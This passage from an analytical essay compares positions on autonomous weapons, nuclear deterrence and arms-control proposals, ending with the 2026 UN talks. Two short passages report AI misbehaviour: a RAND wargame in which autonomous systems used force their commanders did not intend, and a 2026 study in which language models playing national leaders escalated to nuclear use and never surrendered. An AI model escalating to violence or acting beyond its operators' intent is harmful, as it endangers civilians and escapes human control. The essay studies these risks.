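In his 2019 article "When speed kills", Horowitz accepts that fast weapons could tempt a government to strike first. But he also argues, according to Grauer's (2020) summary in *Article Review 137*, that leaders may hesitate because they do not know whether their own autonomous weapons will work or how an enemy's weapons will respond. Horowitz expected little effect on arms races in the short term and was unsure about the longer term.

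Here Horowitz disagrees most clearly with Rickli, who thinks that uncertainty about a rival's AI is itself dangerous. Both can be right, because they mean different kinds of uncertainty. A leader who doubts that an attack will succeed has reason to hold back, but one who doubts that their own country's missiles will survive has reason to act quickly. A leader with both doubts would have to weigh them against each other. Horowitz's argument is therefore strongest for countries with secure nuclear forces, and Rickli's for countries without them.

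Rickli and Horowitz agree that armed forces dislike unpredictable weapons. Rickli infers that armed groups and other unconventional forces will adopt machine-learning weapons first, while Horowitz infers that armies will test such systems thoroughly and keep control of them, especially when nuclear weapons are involved. Horowitz still sees a risk that fear of a very fast conventional defeat could push a government towards more dangerous nuclear plans, such as launching on warning, before enemy warheads land, or giving local commanders advance authority to fire. But nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster one would not necessarily weaken deterrence.

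### How autonomy could steady a crisis

Fast machines can also give leaders more time, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner leaves them longer to decide how to respond. This benefit depends on accuracy, since an earlier false alarm would only cause panic sooner. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that good uses of autonomy could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time, but they also warn that fighting at machine speed could cause unintended escalation.

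Automation could also make retaliation more certain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to help order a nuclear response if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. A rival has less to gain from striking the leaders of a country with such a system, so that country has less reason to fear a strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out this argument but notes that nearly all scholars, including relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from nuclear decisions. Such a system could strengthen deterrence against a deliberate attack and still make an accidental war more likely.

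Losing a machine may also provoke less anger than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said the expected deaths, about 150, would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in "Wargame of Drones" (2022) by having national security professionals play crisis games in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint.

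This is good evidence about single incidents, but the total danger also depends on how many there are. If governments send drones on missions they would never give to pilots, and rivals shoot at them more freely, clashes could become more common. Three times as many incidents, each half as likely to escalate, would raise the overall risk by half. The restraint would also matter little if the lost drone had been guarding a missile submarine.

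### Attackers who escape punishment

Rickli worries that armed groups may not fear retaliation. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from a strike, and thinks the victim will identify it with probability q and then inflict punishment R. The threat of retaliation deters the attacker only if q × R is greater than G. If q falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the victim has to threaten three times as much harm for the same effect. If the attacker has no territory, economy or leaders that the victim can reach, R is close to zero, and even certain identification will not deter it.

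In 2015 Greece asked about tracing an attack to whoever launched it. Autonomy could make this harder, because a drone that flies itself has no radio link leading back to a pilot. Wreckage may show who made the drone, but almost anyone can get commercial parts. In the SIPRI chapter, Rickli also expects states to use other groups to fight for them, which lets a government deny responsibility even when investigators know where the weapon came from.

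The problem arose in September 2019, when drones and cruise missiles that were not fully autonomous hit Saudi oil facilities and briefly cut the country's oil production by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. Investigators had plenty of debris to examine, yet neither government bombed Iran in response. Their decision depended less on identifying the attacker than on whether they were willing to start a larger war.

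Armed groups can sometimes be punished, however. Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State all used drones while they held territory, which gave their enemies targets. Armed groups may also struggle to build advanced autonomous weapons, though those that cannot build them may still be able to buy them. Chertoff argues that such groups need less reliability than armies, because indiscriminate killing may suit their aims, but often lack the practical experience to turn published designs into good weapons. Islamic State's chemical weapons, for instance, followed nearly two decades of work by Iraqi militants.

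A terrorist attack could give two nuclear powers a reason to strike each other first if one blamed the other for it. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes a case in which a group disguises a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system as another country's work, and the state deliberately escalates in reply. This scenario connects Rickli's point about armed groups to the rest of the argument, but it requires a skilled group, a successful disguise and a government that acts before it can check who was responsible.

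### Wargames and experiments

No war has yet tested these claims, so researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), describes a game set in a future East Asian conflict, with China on one side and the United States, Japan and South Korea on the other. Both sides had many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much freedom to give them, and some used that choice to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended, including a case in which autonomous systems used force when the people in charge did not want them to.

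This result fits Rickli's second premise closely. It shows one way a crisis could escalate, but a single game cannot show how often that would happen. There was no matching game without autonomous weapons for comparison, and the designers had to decide how weapons that did not yet exist would behave. Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that games built to study combat are also limited because military and political questions need such different information that one game can rarely examine both rigorously.

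*Out of the Loop Again* reports survey experiments in which British members of parliament and members of the public read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found nuclear threats more credible when an automated system would carry them out. This counts against the simple claim that automation weakens deterrence, since a more credible threat should deter better. That added credibility also gives leaders a reason to adopt a system that could start a war by mistake. However, survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real nuclear crisis.

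In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published "AI Arms and Influence", a study of 21 simulated nuclear crises between the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is the effect of time pressure that Rickli fears. However, the deadline was a fixed number of turns rather than a few minutes to judge a radar warning. No real cities were at risk, and the models played national leaders rather than controlling weapons. The results are therefore more useful for judging Rickli's warning about AI advisers than his claims about autonomous drones.

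## How the position compares with others in the debate

### What Rickli recommends

In his texts, Rickli says more about the danger than about what governments should do, and he takes no position on a ban. In 2019 he asked nuclear powers to communicate clearly about their AI. In *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* (2025), Rickli and Vllasi go further, calling for "international agreements to regulate the emerging domain of AI-enabled autonomy". They report that years of UN debate over a ban have produced only eleven non-binding principles. They welcome a US-led 2023 political declaration on responsible military AI, but note that it lacks support among the major powers.

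Other advice in the same article would be hard to reconcile with a complete ban. Because swarms can overwhelm existing defences, the article urges NATO to invest in AI-driven defences "capable of operating independently against these threats". A system that selects and shoots down drones without a person's approval is an autonomous weapon. Rickli could therefore consistently support a ban only if it exempted such defences.

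He also favours talks between rivals. The GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, have brought together experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States to discuss AI in nuclear command systems, including at a meeting in Geneva in December 2023.

### The legal and ethical case for a ban

Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, starts from the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. It doubts that machines can make these judgements, and fears that courts could not hold anyone responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. It also argues that because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, letting it decide to kill violates the victim's dignity even when the target is lawful.

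Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and ban weapons that operate without it. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, recommended only an immediate moratorium, according to a Human Rights Watch submission to the UN (2024). In 2016 he and another UN expert called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. The submission adds that police forces are also likely to use such weapons, a danger that an argument about deterrence does not address.

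Others who share these concerns want a narrower ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for binding rules against the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, rather than all autonomous weapons. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

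### A binding duty of human control

Sauer (2016) argued for a ban in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, but by 2020 he preferred the word "regulation". *Stepping back from the brink* explains that the law he has in mind would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over military force, rather than prohibit a category of weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw little difference between the two approaches in 2015. Wareham wrote that a ban, which is a negative obligation, would have the same result as a positive obligation to keep control.

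The choice matters more in practice than Wareham suggests. To ban a category of weapons, states must agree on what belongs in it, and they have struggled for years to define autonomous weapons. A duty of control can apply to any use of force, and can be stricter for an officer launching a swarm than for a crew supervising a ship's anti-missile gun. But states can still disagree about what counts as control, and France called the concept "too vague" in 2015.

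Sauer's position is the closest of these to Rickli's, because he thinks the strategic risks of autonomous weapons, as well as the ethical ones, outweigh their military benefits. His rule that a person must approve each attack would ease Rickli's worry about speed by slowing the exchange of fire. It would do little about cost, because an army could obey it and still send hundreds of cheap drones at a city's power stations, as long as people had chosen the targets. Russia's Shahed raids already work roughly this way.

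### The case for permitting autonomous weapons

At the 2015 meeting, only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Israel asked for "an open mind" and said that their prudent use "may even promote compliance" with the laws of war. The United States developed this argument in a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, saying that software could help soldiers notice civilians, aim more accurately and disable munitions that miss their targets. It added that a robot could approach a possible threat first, so that soldiers need not fire in self-defence before they know what they face.

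These benefits are plausible, and guided weapons already provide some of them. They answer the objection that machines will kill more civilians, but not Rickli's objection, because a weapon can spare civilians and still threaten a rival's missiles.

In 2015 the United States, Britain and several other countries also pointed to legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. The Campaign considered these reviews far from enough. They have another weakness for Rickli's purposes, because the lawyers do not normally ask how a rival will react to the weapon.

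A stronger reply to Rickli would be that autonomous weapons can deter attacks. Canada raised this possibility in 2015 when it asked how these weapons could fit into deterrence strategies. A small country with thousands of autonomous drones might convince a larger neighbour that an invasion would fail. The argument works best for weapons that can stop an invasion but cannot reach the neighbour's bases.

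In the SIPRI volume, Bronk argues that potential adversaries, and probably the United States, will not wait for western Europe to decide before building highly autonomous combat aircraft. He thinks Europeans will have little influence on the rules if they seem only to want limits on weapons they neither own nor understand. This competition is a good reason not to disarm alone, but also a reason to seek rules that bind rivals.

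### Export controls and confidence-building

In 2018, Chertoff proposed a more limited measure aimed at armed groups. He wanted states to add military autonomous weapons and their critical components to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their arms exports. A company would then need a licence to sell a listed item abroad, and governments would tell one another about sales and refusals.

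Chertoff recognised that careless wording could harm civilian research. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control surveillance software and accidentally restricted tools that security researchers use to fix flaws. Its members did not agree on a partial remedy until December 2017. Chertoff concluded that the new controls would need a precise definition. He answered the objection that terrorists can simply modify commercial drones by saying that their modifications had so far been crude, as with a Mexican cartel drone that carried its bomb on a string.

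Events have undermined his assumption that few countries outside the group would develop such weapons. China and Iran are not members, and Iran has supplied drones to the Houthis and to Russia, which is a member. Chertoff did not expect export controls to be enough on their own. He compared them to one of several overlapping sieves, each making acquisition a little harder. Even effective controls would not restrain two states that build their own weapons.

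Confidence-building measures do address rival states. In 2021 Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on rules for warships that met at sea. Rivals could agree, for instance, on how uncrewed craft should behave near each other and which areas they should avoid, without giving up any weapons or revealing their code.

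This measure is close to Rickli's own advice about communication and is probably the easiest for rivals to accept. It could prevent a peacetime collision from turning into a battle. It would help less once war had begun, when each side would have reason to break the rules, and it would not make attacks more expensive.

### Lawful weapons that destabilise

These positions rest on different reasons, so people who hold them disagree about which weapons are dangerous. For example, Bronk writes in his chapter that finding and destroying an enemy's air-defence radars in a major war does not require subtle legal judgements about civilian harm. Prototype American X-45 aircraft had shown by 2005 that they could do this as a group. Yet if such aircraft destroyed the defences around a country's nuclear forces, its leaders might feel pressure to use those forces before losing them.

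The comparison below includes landmines, which *Swords and Shields* counts as very simple autonomous weapons. The ratings are rough judgements.

| System | Legal and ethical difficulty | Danger to stability between nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | High: it cannot tell a soldier from a child | Low: it holds ground and threatens no distant target |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Low in open sea | Usually low, though it can protect an attacking fleet |
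| Drone that hunts air-defence radars | Fairly low in a major war | High if it exposes nuclear forces |
| Unarmed drone that follows missile submarines | Low: it attacks nobody | High if it works, or if a rival believes it does |

If engineers built a machine that obeyed the laws of war perfectly, Human Rights Watch's argument about civilian casualties would no longer hold, but Rickli's argument about strategic stability would. The objection from dignity would also still hold, because it does not depend on how well the machine performs.

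A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that many lawful weapons are destabilising. Accurate conventional missiles can also threaten nuclear forces, and most governments do not want to ban them. Rickli therefore has to show that autonomy adds a danger of its own. He does this better with his points about speed and unpredictable software than with his point about cost, which applies equally to cheap weapons that people control.

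The last row is a more awkward case for Rickli. Unarmed tracking drones and software that advises a president are two of the dangers that concern him most, but neither is a weapon, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them and they would need separate rules.

### What a ban based on stability would need

A humanitarian ban can do some good without the great powers. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines never included the United States, Russia or China, but a country that joined and cleared its minefields still protected its people. A ban meant to preserve a military balance depends much more on rivals taking part. If one rival gives up its swarms and the other does not, the first may become easier to attack.

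One reply is that restraint by one side can still reduce the risk of accidents. An army that requires a person's approval before its swarms fire can interrupt automatic escalation, whatever its rival does. But it would lose more drones while it waited for approval, so its commanders might drop the rule when they most needed it.

Rivals would also want proof that the other side was complying. Bronk notes that many long-range anti-ship and radar-seeking missiles can already find and choose targets when set to "war mode", although forces do not currently use them that way. Inspecting such a missile in storage would not show which setting its owner would use in a war.

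Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggested a partial solution in 2013. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of the human decision behind each attack and give an international body a digital fingerprint of it, which would expose any later tampering. Inspectors could ask for the record after a suspicious strike. These checks might reveal a violation afterwards, but they could not stop a country from changing its software on the first day of a war.

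A stability-based ban might also spare defensive systems, as Rickli's advice to NATO requires, but defensive weapons can also support an attack. An exemption would be easier to enforce if it specified permitted targets, such as incoming missiles and drones, rather than relying on the owner to say whether a weapon is defensive. An invader could still use the exempt weapons to protect its troops.

### How far states have taken up the stability argument

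In 2016 the CCW's informal expert meeting recommended a formal group to continue the work. Its list of possible topics included effects on regional and global security, the threshold for armed conflict, the risk of an arms race, and the spread of weapons to armed groups. The eleven principles of 2019 cover only part of this list. Under one of them, states should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, as Rickli had urged in 2015, but strategic stability does not appear in any of them.

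The forum helps to explain the omission, since the CCW is part of the law of war. SIPRI reports complaints that this legal focus leaves out unintended escalation and strategic stability. The expert group later began drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its 2024 and 2025 drafts dealt mainly with the laws of war, human control, legal reviews and responsibility.

In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported on 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a report, but Løvold (2026) called it "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, an organisation that favours binding rules.

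The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed starting negotiations. According to Løvold, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms were gone from the text by 3:30 on Saturday morning.

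ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay. One draft from the same week would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only where necessary. Such an agreement might not affect Bronk's radar-hunting aircraft.

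The UN General Assembly has gone further in its statements. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, expressing concern about global security and regional and international stability, including the risk of an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed.

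The Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. It could start talks outside the CCW on a treaty that no single country could veto. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) found that other forums were becoming more important, although the CCW remained the most important. A treaty made elsewhere could set a humanitarian standard, as the mine ban did, but without Russia and the United States it would do much less for stability between nuclear powers.
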